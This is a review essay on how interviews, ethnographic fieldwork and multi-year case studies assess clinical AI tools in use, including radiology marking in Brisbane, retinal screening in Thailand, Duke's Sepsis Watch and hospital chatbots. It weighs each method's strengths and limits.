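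The interviewees also described a fragmented interface and uneven training, which both added to their mental effort. The researchers recommend clear directives, defined responsibility for each role, consistent training and closer integration. Each recommendation addresses a complaint, but the researchers did not test whether any would help.

### Radiologists before and after a launch

*Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* (Naicker, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) followed a public hospital in Brisbane as it introduced a commercial tool that marks possible findings on CT scans. Four radiologists had tried the tool in 2021 and informally reported liking it. The researchers then held 43 interviews with radiologists, registrars (radiologists in training) and radiographers in three rounds, one in the year before the launch, one during the eight-week rollout,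 and one in the year after it. They coded what people said as barriers or enablers and counted both. The per-interview figures below are their counts divided by the number of interviews.

| Phase | Interviews | Barriers | Barriers per interview | Enablers | Enablers per interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 16 | 56 | 3.5 | 18 | 1.1 |
| Rollout | 9 | 55 | 6.1 | 14 | 1.6 |
| After launch | 18 | 82 | 4.6 | 33 | 1.8 |

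Barriers per interview peaked during the rollout and then fell. The raw counts rose after the launch, but the researchers also held twice as many interviews then as during the rollout. The per-interview rate is still a rough guide, because a passing complaint counts as much as a fault that makes a consultant give up on the tool. Naicker and colleagues treat the counts only as a descriptive aid.

The change in what people complained about is more informative. Before the launch, nearly half the barriers (26 of 56) concerned the organisation, such as poor planning and training. During the rollout, more than half (31 of 55) concerned the technology. The tool added image series that nobody had explained. One consultant held back finished reports for hours in case more of its output arrived, and another complained that it had circled faeces in the bowel. A year later, some radiologists found it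 modestly useful as a second check after their own reading, while others ignored it. There is no record that the four people who liked the tool in 2021 had foreseen this.

Only nine people took part in more than one round, and the researchers treated every interview as a separate data point. Some of the shift from hope to irritation could therefore reflect a change in who was interviewed. Comparing those nine people's earlier and later interviews would have helped to settle this.

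### Wider samples in Europe

Goerss, Byskov and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, spoke to 55 people, individually and in groups, at five sites in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland. Their project, CAIDX, recruited participants by word of mouth. One researcher coded only the sessions with the 16 participants in Rostock, Germany, and partners at the other sites then compared the draft results with notes on their own interviews. The partners could correct an interpretation that did not fit their hospitals, but a theme that came up only in Denmark was less likely to get into the results than one that came up in Rostock.

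The interviewees included software developers, lawyers, managers and IT staff as well as clinicians, and they were talking about AI projects in general. Their accounts are therefore better evidence of how hospitals buy tools than of how clinicians use them. Several described a dilemma in which hospitals leave doctors out of early decisions to protect their time, then get products that don't suit the doctors' work. Staff also found the buying process opaque, and people in the same hospital sometimes understood it differently. Users of a finished tool, such as the nurses in Singapore, would seldom see these earlier stages.

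Cancer clinicians were much more positive. For *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, Khumalo and Alaqra interviewed 18 professionals in cancer care and one AI developer, most of whom were using, introducing or evaluating AI tools. Interviewees reported lighter workloads and time savings, though perceived savings may not match measured ones. One participant said that an evaluation of a breast-screening tool had found 29% more cancers than two radiologists working without it. An interview can show that this figure impressed a clinician, but the evaluation is the evidence for it.

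The cancer clinicians disagreed about whether they needed to know how a tool reached its result, and some thought it mattered less for images, because a radiologist can check the same picture. The staff in Singapore, who had no picture to check, distrusted CARES-ML partly because they could not see what went into it and partly because they had little evidence that it improved outcomes. The two studies suggest that users ask for less explanation when they can verify an output themselves. The Brisbane radiologists could verify every mark, but several resented the tool because checking each false mark took time. Being able to check an output therefore probably helps trust only as long as there isn't too much to check. This is a hypothesis drawn from three different hospital settings, and it would be worth testing by varying the false-alarm rate of a single tool.

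### Tools in use and imagined tools

The Singapore staff had used the software they described, but many interviewees in this literature have never seen the tool they are asked about. *Task-Technology Fit of Artificial Intelligence-based clinical decision support systems*, a review of qualitative studies, distinguishes mock AI, which does not yet run on real data, from test AI, which clinicians try on written cases, and implemented AI, which clinicians use in practice.

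Of the 111 studies that Hogg and colleagues reviewed, the tool was in clinical use in 56, simulated in 24 and hypothetical in 31. Their search ended in April 2021, and 66 of the studies concerned software that followed rules written by experts. Hospitals have used such software for decades, so the share in clinical use was probably lower among machine-learning tools.

A later review, *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on artificial intelligence in patient care* (Henzler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025), similarly found that 62 of 72 studies published up to February 2024 were about hypothetical or scenario-based AI. The two reviews are not directly comparable, because 43 of the 72 studies were quantitative, and researchers can run a questionnaire about AI in general without any tool. *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI* looked for studies of actual experience and found only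 25 in more than 10,000 records, 13 of them purely qualitative.

Interviews about tools that have not been built can show what people value and fear. In *Healthcare professionals’ perspectives on the utility of chronic postsurgical pain prediction profiles*, researchers asked surgical staff about predictions of long-term pain after an operation while the tool was still being designed. The staff were sceptical that such predictions would fit clinical reality and warned that a high predicted risk could lead to a patient being refused surgery. This warning is a good reason to set rules before anyone builds the tool. But staff need to use a tool before they can report problems such as a fragmented interface or a score that nobody feels responsible for.

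Forecasts from the first round in Brisbane can be compared with what happened after the launch, which is rarely possible. A consultant who already knew other commercial tools predicted that radiologists could spend all day on the marks, and clutter did become one of the main complaints. The hope that the tool would ease registrars' workload mostly failed. Before the launch, one registrar said it would be almost negligent not to look at the output, but afterward a consultant admitted to usually ignoring it. These were different people, so this isn't evidence that either changed their mind. Still, forecasts based on experience with similar software were probably more reliable, and clinicians' predictions about their own diligence deserve the least weight.

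Interviews before a launch can also change what a hospital does. In *Implementing a Commercial AI Fracture Detection Tool in Health Care*, radiologists said beforehand that they would need to see the software validated on local patients to trust it, and the project team used such findings in its decisions.

When a study counts how many people raised a concern about an unbuilt or experimental tool, the number who share that concern may be higher, because someone who did not mention it might well have agreed with it if asked. *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma* concerns an experimental model for an aggressive brain cancer. Six of 13 patients and six of 14 caregivers expressed reservations about its experimental nature, but none of the 15 neurosurgeons did, perhaps because they took it for granted that a research model is experimental.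 Four neurosurgeons expressed doubts about its accuracy or applicability, but no patient or caregiver did.

### Two analyses of the same transcripts

In 2024 a Dutch team interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts to find out what information clinicians need about AI tools that advise on decisions. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) describe how they later reanalysed the same transcripts using different ideas. They first coded the interviews to the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, then regrouped the material into five themes of their own. Finally, they interpreted the themes through concepts from science and technology studies, a field that examines how knowledge and technology shape society and are shaped by it.

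The original study was based on the assumption that more and better information would lead to safe use. On the second analysis, no single package of information could suit everyone, because which information was relevant depended on a clinician's role, experience and patients. Clinicians also learned about tools by trying them out, which Mingels and colleagues call tinkering. For example, one clinician described entering an age of 70 for a patient who was 80 but unusually fit, to see how the prediction changed. Clinicians left much of the judgement about whether to trust a tool to developers and review boards, but were still responsible for the result.

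A hospital following the first approach would write a better information sheet, while one following the second might give clinicians supervised time to experiment and tell them whom to call when an output looks wrong. Computer logs would not reveal the false age in the example, because they would show only a 70-year-old patient. The prediction for that invented patient may not fit the real one, and a clinician who acts on it is using the model in a way that its accuracy test did not cover.

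The two analyses do not show that the interviews were unreliable. Reliability means that repeating a procedure gives a similar result, but the Dutch team changed the question, the codes and the theory between analyses. Two researchers worked on both, so the comparison also cannot show how far independent analysts would agree. An example of a reliability failure would be two analysts applying the same code to the same passage and disagreeing about whether the clinician had described entering a false age.

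The re-analysis does show that the themes researchers report depend on the question they ask, so a list of themes is not an inventory of what clinicians think. The team chose the second question after the interviews, so the interview guide had not covered responsibility or experimentation. Remarks on those subjects are stronger evidence in one respect, because the interviewer is less likely to have prompted them. But the interviewer also had little reason to follow them up, and nobody knows what the participants who didn't mention those subjects would have said. Similarly, the fracture-detection team found during its study that NASSS captured change over time poorly. It added a framework about information infrastructure, which made it more sensitive to how the workflow and technical dependencies evolved.

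### Missing people, memory and courtesy

Critics of interview studies have three main complaints: the wrong people take part, they misremember, and they are too polite.

The Dutch team invited 26 clinicians. Eight agreed, eight declined for lack of time and ten gave no reason. Clinicians with no time for an interview are probably also those whom an extra screen would burden most. A company director in the CAIDX interviews had noticed the same problem at meetings on AI, which tended to attract the head physician or a researcher when the company also wanted to hear from emergency-room staff. Studies usually address this by including non-users, as Khumalo and Alaqra did in small numbers. CARES-ML users could explain why they found the score unhelpful, but the study included no one who had avoided it from the start.

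Naicker and colleagues had a better way to recruit interviewees when a tool is introduced across a whole department. They used the department's organisational chart to find people in different roles, whether or not those people liked the tool. This reached radiologists who saw the tool's output every day and disregarded it. These radiologists know more about the tool than an outsider who has never opened it. But even a sample like this cannot show what proportion of the department ignores the tool.

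When people describe routine work from memory, they tend to report what they usually do or think they ought to do, so interviewers usually ask about specific incidents. A consultant who recalls the day the tool circled faeces is giving a checkable account of a particular error, and one such account is enough to show that the error can happen. But absurd mistakes are easier to remember than correct marks, so a collection of incidents will make a tool look worse than it is. It may also make the tool look safer than it is, if the dangerous errors were plausible and nobody noticed them.

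Interviewees may give polite answers instead of frank ones, and researchers can do more about this than about the other criticisms of interview studies. In the Brisbane study, the interviewer had no authority over the staff, and he promised that department leaders would not see identifiable answers and that nothing said would affect anyone's evaluation. A cautious registrar might still have held back, because a colleague on the project sent the recruitment emails from inside the department and the researchers discussed their findings with senior clinicians there. But the interviews were blunt, which suggests that many did not hold back. One senior consultant compared the tool to a registrar "with clever ideas, but they're all wrong".

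Politeness mostly inflates praise, so a complaint is usually stronger evidence than a compliment. Among specialists, though, scepticism about AI can be the respectable answer, because a doctor who admits to relying on software may sound less competent. Readers can judge such pressures only if they know who conducted the interviews. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Huotari, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026) assessed 26 studies of professionals other than doctors and rated 15 as not addressing how the researcher might have influenced the research.

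### Stated trust and what people do with advice

Even if an interviewer spoke to a representative group of staff with perfect memories and no wish to please, the interviews would be weak evidence about reliance, because people can't report mistakes they don't know they made. People who follow wrong advice usually don't know it was wrong, since they would probably have rejected it if they had noticed the error. Similarly, a radiologist who dismisses a correct mark may never learn that it was correct.

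Experiments can detect when clinicians accept wrong advice or reject right advice, because the researchers know which advice is right. The nurses and physicians in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues accepted half of the wrong recommendations, whereas the dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* mostly kept their own wrong answers when the AI was right. Both groups could have sincerely told an interviewer something like "I use it, but I rely on my own judgement". Neither experiment shows how often these mistakes happen on a hospital ward, but together they suggest that clinicians who sincerely describe themselves as cautious can behave very differently.

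The interviews with cancer clinicians hint at this gap. One participant was sure they never trusted AI blindly. Others had seen colleagues accept its findings too readily, and one thought younger staff were especially prone to this. The clinicians who agreed to an interview may have been the careful ones. People also probably notice lapses in others that they miss in themselves. Reports that colleagues over-rely on AI are therefore stronger evidence than clinicians' assurances that they themselves do not, but neither shows how common over-reliance is.

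Interviews also cannot establish whether clinicians' distrust of a tool is justified. Naicker and colleagues conclude that the tool's early failures in Brisbane caused mistrust that persisted after its performance improved. Yet they also report that problems with accuracy, reliability and speed remained unresolved after the launch, and they had no measurements of the tool's local accuracy. If the tool had improved, the radiologists' distrust was outdated and retraining might help, but if it had not, their distrust was justified and retraining them to trust it would make care worse. The hospital would need accuracy figures from before and after the reported improvement to know which was true.

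Interviews are good evidence about the reasons and beliefs behind trust. In the CAIDX study, a radiologist assumed that someone responsible had checked every program that appeared on the desktop. Goerss and colleagues argue that users must do much of the quality control themselves, because the certification rules are poorly suited to AI. An experiment with prepared cases would be unlikely to uncover the radiologist's assumption, and a hospital can correct it without knowing how many people share it. Interviews can also establish that staff believe nobody is responsible for errors, or that they distrust a score because they can't see its inputs.

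Interviewees' descriptions of their own habits are most useful for suggesting what to investigate. One Brisbane consultant said they usually wrote the report before looking at the AI output and tended not to change it afterwards. If that is accurate and common, the tool can have had little effect on reports, even if radiologists say they value a second look. The hospital could check by comparing when each radiologist opened the output with when they made any later changes to the report. Claims about how often staff follow the tool, or whether they follow it more when it is right, need that kind of record or an experiment, even if all the interviewees agree.

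## Watching AI tools in use: eye screening in Thailand and sepsis alerts at Duke

A researcher who sits beside radiologists can see whether they write the report before or after reading the AI output, but an interviewer has to take their word for it. Interviewees also tend to talk about the tool and may leave out the dim room, the long queue outside, the message that never reaches the next shift, or a task they repeat forty times a day.

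Fieldwork of this kind is called ethnography when researchers stay in a place long enough to interpret what people do there in light of its customs. Most ethnographers also interview people, because an observer can see a nurse put off calling a doctor, but only the nurse can explain why.

Two of the best-known cases are an eye-screening system in Thailand and a sepsis alert at Duke University Hospital in the United States. The developers of both tools had also tested their accuracy, so readers can compare those results with what the qualitative studies found.

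### Accurate readings of good photographs

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes, and it can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, so nurses in local clinics photographed patients' retinas and sent the pictures to specialists elsewhere. Google developed deep-learning software, trained on graded photographs, to read such pictures.

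Raumviboonsuk, Chotcomwongse and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, tested the software on 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme, using the grades of an international panel of retinal specialists as the reference standard. The software detected 97% of the cases that were moderate or worse, the stage at which a patient should see an eye doctor, while human graders detected 74%. The software raised slightly more false alarms, with a specificity of 96% against the graders' 98%.

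All 25,326 photographs were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge. This restriction is reasonable when comparing readers, because an unreadable picture is little help in judging who reads better. In a clinic, however, a patient whose photograph is blurred still needs an answer.

### Eleven clinics

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede describes regular visits over eight months to clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, alongside a separate study of the software's performance.

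Before the software arrived, nurses looked at each photograph first. Most felt able to tell whether a retina was abnormal but not how severe the disease was. They emailed normal-looking photographs to a specialist in batches covering several weeks, and the results usually took another one to two weeks. Some nurses sent worrying photographs by instant message and got an answer within days, or occasionally hours.

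The software was meant to give a result while the patient was still in the clinic. Nurses also hoped it would improve their own reading of the photographs and give them something to show the doctors who dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one nurse told the researchers. Accuracy studies don't measure this second benefit, although it could affect whether nurses welcome the tool.

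The developers had trained the eye-screening software on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any picture below a set standard. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) that the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images it rejected had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day. Nurses sometimes lost time retaking or editing the pictures, and they were especially frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a rejected image and thought the trip unnecessary.

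The software rejected these images by design. A strict standard protects accuracy, because a dark patch may hide the damage the software is meant to detect. A looser standard would give more patients an immediate answer, but more of those answers would probably be wrong. The developers could have anticipated this trade-off without visiting a clinic, but they needed the clinics to learn how often the software would reject pictures taken in an ordinary room and how much trouble each rejection would cause a patient who lived far from an eye specialist.

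The internet connection also caused delays, because the software ran on remote servers and the clinics had to upload every image. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours. This is one person's account of one clinic, but a test on stored photographs could not have revealed the delay.

NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral could mean travel and expense. If they mostly discouraged people who lived far away or could not afford the journey, the accuracy figures would come from a sample that underrepresented those people, and nothing in the results would show it.

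Beede's team used what it saw to change the procedure for images the model could not grade, without changing the model itself. The original protocol required a referral for every patient with such an image. Under the new protocol, an eye specialist reviewed the image together with the patient's medical records and decided whether the patient needed to travel.

### Different denominators

The largest test of the software in routine care was a prospective study, which follows patients from screening onwards. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022), Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues used the software at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. They considered 7,940 patients and included 7,651 in the analysis. Regional retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure.

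For sight-threatening disease, the software was 94.7% accurate and the specialists 93.5%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The software's sensitivity was higher, at 91.4% against 84.8%, and specificity was almost identical. These are strong results, and the specialists were a more demanding comparison than the graders of 2019.

The software could have 94.7% accuracy and still reject a fifth of its images, because the published figures are shares of different things.

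| Result | Share of what | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 97% detected (2019) | Gradable photographs that showed referable disease | Photographs too poor to grade |
| More than a fifth rejected | Photographs that nurses put through the software in clinics | Patients who never reached the camera |
| 94.7% accurate (2022) | Patients whose result researchers compared with the reference standard | People who did not join the study or whom it excluded |
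| 31.5% referred (2022) | All 7,651 patients in the analysis | Whether the patients attended the appointment |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that nurses take 1,000 photographs. The software rejects 200 and reads 95% of the remaining 800 correctly, so only 760 of the 1,000 photographs, or 76%, yield a correct result on the spot. A developer comparing two models needs the 95% figure, while a clinic manager deciding how many patients to book needs the 76% figure.

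Counting patients instead of photographs changes the figure again, because each patient has two eyes. If the software rejects 20% of photographs and the two eyes fail independently, 36% of patients will have at least one rejected image:

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

If a dark room spoils both photographs whenever it spoils one, the figure is 20%. The true figure is probably in between, since the same nurse takes both photographs in the same room.

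The referral rate in the prospective study also doesn't show how many patients travelled only because of a bad photograph. The 2,412 referred patients, 31.5% of the total, included people with retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight or ungradable images.

Raumviboonsuk and colleagues conclude that a large programme must take workflow and local conditions into account. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, a journal commentary on their study, describes its lessons about feasibility and the delivery of care as more valuable than its accuracy results. The commentary also lists open questions, including whether patients are more likely to follow a referral if they get it immediately. The study had no comparison group of clinics without the software, so it cannot show whether screening with the software saved anyone's sight.

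The prospective study screened its last patients in March 2020. Neither its results nor the fieldwork shows how many Thai clinics kept the software afterwards or whether any used it routinely in 2026.

### Sepsis Watch before the launch

Duke had already had a bad experience with automated alerts. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that an earlier system put a pop-up in the health record more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) gives a lower figure, reporting that nurses dismissed 63.4% of the alerts.

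Elish, an anthropologist, joined the project while a Duke team was preparing Sepsis Watch to replace an older alert system. Her early paper draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation in the emergency department and the cardiac intensive care unit. Clinicians kept bringing up the old alerts. The project leaders also found that managers responded to statistics, while doctors and nurses were more interested in what had happened to particular patients.

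The clinicians on the project believed that hospitals usually failed sepsis patients after detection, because someone forgot or delayed a treatment step. US hospitals must report how well they comply with a treatment protocol with dozens of steps in the first six hours. The team therefore built much of Sepsis Watch to track treatment. The team aimed to manage sepsis better and did not promise fewer deaths.

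The model calculated a risk score every hour for each adult patient. To avoid another flood of pop-ups, the team sent the results to an iPad monitored by a rapid response nurse, who specialises in patients anywhere in the hospital whose condition is getting worse. If a patient was at high risk or already met the criteria for sepsis, the nurse phoned the emergency physician in charge, who decided whether to treat. The nurse had clear instructions not to diagnose or treat sepsis independently.

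The score was easy to misunderstand. The app marked patients in red when their score was above 60%, which sounds like a better than even chance of sepsis. But the positive predictive value at that threshold was 20%, so about four in five calls prompted by a red score alone would concern a patient who was not going to develop sepsis. A nurse had to keep making these calls to busy doctors without being able to say why the score was high, because the team had decided not to provide explanations for the model's scores.

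### The nurses' repair work

Sepsis Watch went live in the emergency department in November 2018, according to Experientia's *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked*. Some doctors did not know about it in the first weeks and were puzzled by the calls.

In *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins describe how the nurses made the system work. In their terms, a new technology causes breakages in an organisation's social structure, such as its lines of authority or the usual route of information, that somebody has to repair. When a nurse phones a doctor to raise a diagnosis because of a score, the call disturbs the usual hierarchy. The nurses dealt with this by thinking about how to present each score and by managing the doctors' reactions as well as their own. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a summary of a talk with one of the nurses and the programme manager,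 adds that the nurses used their knowledge of the team's schedules.

In a WIRED article, *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, one of those nurses, Dina Sarro, described having no good answer when doctors asked why the software had flagged a patient. Duke's emergency department was still using the tool at the time, and the article gives the nurses' new ways of working much of the credit.

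The design included the phone call but not the tact, and Sendak and colleagues describe the interactions that made the tool usable as unexpected. They also report that staff may have trusted the model too much early in the pilot and then adjusted. They base this on usage patterns over time as well as observation, which makes it stronger evidence than a nurse's recollection of becoming more careful.

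Repair work helps explain how a tool with a 20% predictive value could be tolerable. It also makes Duke's approach harder to copy. Duke licensed the model to a company in July 2019, but a buyer would get the software without the nurses who had learned when to call which doctor. One project leader told Elish that the model would need fresh validation at another hospital. The fieldwork suggests that the phone calls would also need testing there, although a study of one hospital cannot show how much repair work another would need.

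The agreement between the two accounts is weaker support than it may seem, because Elish contributed to both and they draw on overlapping fieldwork. Over the whole project, an independently funded anthropologist on the team carried out 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The WIRED interview with Sarro is a useful separate statement from someone who did the work, but it gives only one nurse's view.

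None of this shows whether patients did better. Sendak and colleagues had registered a trial with outcomes specified in advance and had discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets, but they had no outcome results when they wrote the paper. The case is good evidence of how nurses made the alerts acceptable, but it cannot show that the effort was worth it without the trial's results.

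### Tools that staff do not take up

Watching people use a tool is of limited help when they have stopped using it or never started, and researchers then have to find out what happened instead. In the Canadian emergency department where nurses had no time to print the AI-generated medical histories, the doctors had a second reason for disregarding them. The review *Bridging the Gap* reports that the doctors found the software good at simple complaints, such as a broken leg, but poor at making sense of patients with several problems. If the hospital had looked only at the missing printouts, it might have fixed the printing and found that the doctors still ignored the histories.

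Skin cancer is a good subject for such research because British hospitals are quickly adopting AI for it, with uneven results. The tools assess photographs of suspicious moles and other lesions so that patients with harmless ones need not wait for a specialist. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (2026) examined 24 NHS trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals in England. It found no consistent reduction in the share of patients waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved after introducing the tool and others got worse.

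Waiting-time data can't explain that difference. If patients in one trust mostly wait for a biopsy, for example, faster triage will do little to shorten their wait, and a researcher who followed referrals through the department could notice this within days. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all 18 trusts in the region are to get a tool called DERM, which 25 trusts in England already use. The manufacturer's own monitoring data indicate that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers, but it could do so without changing waiting times.

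Ethnographers have begun to study why such tools do or don't become part of ordinary care. Howe, Smak Gregoor and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding artificial intelligence in healthcare*, followed a Dutch skin-cancer app for three years and analysed its legitimacy, roughly whether the people and institutions that must accept a tool regard it as proper. An app can have satisfied users and still fail to become part of the health system if, say, insurers or doctors' associations don't accept it. Howe's doctoral thesis (2026) includes the ethnography as a chapter, alongside a health technology assessment of an AI-powered skin-cancer app, so readers can compare the two kinds of evidence.

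OxSTaR's *SHAIPE* is an ethnography of how AI fits into dermatology at Oxford University Hospitals, conducted by engineers, psychologists and clinicians. Its listed methods include observation, interviews, focus groups and design sessions with clinicians. The researchers are asking whether AI is feasible and acceptable there, and also whether the department has a clinical need for it, so they could find that it doesn't. The group has not yet listed any publications, so the study shows how researchers approach the problem but not yet why a department turns a tool down.

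A second, narrower Oxford project studies one AI tool already in use in NHS skin-cancer services. The Health Research Authority's *Exploring the use of an AI-enabled tool in NHS skin cancer care* describes a plan for a doctoral researcher to watch clinics without taking part, interview staff and patients, and ask some of them to think aloud as they work. Thinking aloud can reveal steps that people take without noticing, but it can also change those steps, because a dermatologist who has to explain each decision may take more care than usual.

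### What the observer changes and misses

The same difficulty affects all observation, but staff tend to behave better while someone is watching, so the direction of the error is often predictable. If a nurse takes a shortcut in front of a researcher, other nurses probably take it when nobody is there, but seeing a nurse check every alert carefully is weaker evidence of what happens at night. The presence of Beede's team would not have affected the slow connection, but it may have led nurses to take more care with their photographs, in which case the software would reject even more of them in an ordinary week.

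Researchers can reduce the effect by staying longer, since few people can keep up a performance for months. They can also look for records made before they arrived, such as old logbooks or a handwritten list of phone numbers taped to a monitor.

Short visits are a harder problem. Thirty hours is two and a half twelve-hour nursing shifts, out of the thousands of hours for which an emergency department is open each year. Whether that is enough depends on how often the event of interest occurs. If it happens at random with an average rate of $r$ per hour, the chance of seeing it at least once in $t$ hours is

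$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}$$

In thirty hours of observation, an observer has a 99% chance of seeing a workaround that occurs twice a shift, but only a 26% chance of seeing a dangerous mix-up that occurs once in 100 hours. A practice missing from the field notes is therefore unlikely to be common, but the observer could easily have missed a rare and serious error. Incident reports and interviews cover longer periods and are better suited to finding such errors.

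The timing of a visit matters as well as its length. An ethnographer who came to Duke only in the first weeks might have reported that staff trusted the model too much. One who came only at the end of the pilot could have concluded that the nurses had always known how to handle the scores.

The last objection concerns who employs the observers. According to Experientia's *Google Health’s human-centred observational study on AI’s real-world problems*, Beede and five of six co-authors worked for Google. The sixth, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk of Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok, also led the accuracy studies. Google and the hospital paid for the prospective study. At Duke, the people who wrote about the design of Sepsis Watch had built it, and a project leader commented on a draft of Elish's first paper. The Oxford group includes the trust's chief digital officer and one of its consultant dermatologists.

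In Thailand, such ties make some of the findings more believable, because Google's employees had little to gain from reporting that their software turned away more than a fifth of the images. The same ties are a reason for more caution about favourable findings, such as Beede's suggestion that the software could help nurses identify disease confidently and speed up referrals. As insiders, Beede and colleagues could also change the protocol when they saw patients making needless trips.

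The developer's influence is more likely to show in the questions the researchers did not ask. Beede's team recommended improvements to the software and to the way clinics used it. Before the software arrived, patients waited weeks for results, partly because nurses sent their photographs in batches and a specialist had to find time to read them. Emailing the photographs daily and paying specialists for a few more hours might also have shortened the wait, but the study did not compare the software with that alternative.

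## Case studies over time and across several hospitals

The Thai fieldwork ended too early to show whether the clinics kept the software. Researchers who follow a tool for years can find that out, and can see what had changed in the hospital by the time staff adopted or dropped it. Researchers who compare several hospitals can check whether a problem in one also appears in others with different managers, computers and suppliers. Both designs take a lot of time, so researchers usually talk to fewer people in each place.

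### A successful pilot and a shutdown

Yeow and colleagues studied ChatAI, a hospital chatbot whose pilot went well. In early 2020 the hospital's innovation centre asked the start-up behind it to try the chatbot in the emergency department, and the trial ran from May 2020 to mid-2021. Doctors there had needed two to three minutes to look up who was on duty, and the chatbot cut this to five to ten seconds.

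| Date | Event | What the researchers could draw on |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to mid-2021 | Emergency department pilot | The pilot's reported timings and later interviews |
| December 2023 | Launch across the hospital | Later interviews |
| About July 2024 | Hospital moves its rosters to a new app | Interviews and meeting minutes |
| February 2025 | Shutdown | Interviews and meeting minutes |

The chatbot launched two and a half years after the pilot ended. By then the hospital had introduced a new electronic record and shared folders, so staff had other ways to look things up. Managers doubted that the chatbot would save time across the whole hospital, so they bought 1,000 licences for the first year and gave the first ones to senior doctors. Government rules on hospital data also required them to run the chatbot on a secure cloud service with substantial monthly fees.

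The chatbot relied on a representative in each department to upload content and keep it current, which was extra work with no obvious benefit to them. When the pharmacy converted its drug data from spreadsheets to PDF files, the chatbot could no longer answer drug questions directly and sent users the whole file. Few of the people with licences used the chatbot.

The innovation centre then moved licences from inactive users to junior doctors and nurses, who are on their feet all day and need answers on a phone. It also ran training workshops and helped upload the handbook for junior doctors. Licence activations and queries both rose fourfold. Activations were bound to rise when keener people got the licences, but the rise in queries suggests that the new users had a use for the chatbot.

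Yeow and colleagues attribute what followed to three changes that the innovation centre did not control. First, the outside agency that managed the hospital's IT announced after the launch that it had to approve every new upload. Department representatives now had to submit a form for each one, the agency could not keep up, and the content went out of date. Second, the hospital moved its rosters to the new app, which could not connect to the chatbot. Rosters had always been the content people looked up most, and many active users switched to the new app because the chatbot no longer gave them the right person to call. Third, some departments began sharing files through the shared-folder system, which also had a phone app, and stopped using the chatbot.

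At the end of the first year, the innovation centre compared costs with benefits and found that staff used the chatbot far too little to justify the licences, cloud fees and support staff. It recommended closing the service.

The roster link is the best-supported part of this account. The change happened at a known time, it removed the most popular content, and the researchers could identify where the users went. It also shows how a correct pilot result can stop mattering. After July 2024 the chatbot could presumably still find a name in seconds, but the name came from an old roster.

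The study can't show how much each of the three changes contributed, because they overlapped and use had been low from the start. The decision to close also depended on price, and a hospital that paid less for hosting might have kept the same chatbot with the same number of users. There is also less evidence for the early period, because the minutes of the 19 meetings begin in May 2024. They can confirm the order of events around the roster change but not around the launch. The researchers interviewed each of the 16 participants once, so they could reconstruct how the project changed over time but not how any one doctor's opinion of it changed.

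### A pilot that grew

Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) built a language-model chatbot into the patient record at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, and describe the work in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. A doctor opens it from a patient's file and can ask it to summarise the history, find an old test result or draft part of a note. It runs on the hospital's own server, and each answer lists the documents it draws on.

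In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians from nine specialties held 482 conversations with the assistant. The researchers report that 18 of the physicians (64%) used it daily and that five stopped after first trying it. The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, and 561 of them used it at least once a week after their first try.

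The number of users increased greatly, but average monthly use per person fell. The pilot physicians averaged about 17 conversations each in a month, while the later users averaged between 14 and 15 over five months. The comparison is slightly unfair because people joined throughout the period and the later group included students, but even if the typical user had only half the period, the monthly rate would be about a third of the pilot's. Griot and colleagues suspect that the pilot volunteers were unusually keen and made more effort because they were being studied, which is known as the Hawthorne effect.

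The 561 weekly users are 55% of the people who tried the assistant, not 55% of the hospital's clinicians. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure whether it saved time, because they said that would need a controlled study. They report how many physicians gave up during the pilot but no interviews that would explain why.

### Telling the two pilots apart

| | ChatAI | Brussels assistant |
|---|---|---|
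| Pilot | One department, about a year | 28 volunteers in nine specialties, one month |
| Pilot result | Look-ups took seconds instead of minutes | Most participants used it daily; no timings |
| Main source of content | Rosters and files that staff uploaded | Patient records that staff already kept |
| Access after launch | 1,000 licences for about 6,000 staff | Physicians, nurses and students |
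| Follow-up after launch | Over 14 months, to closure | Five months |

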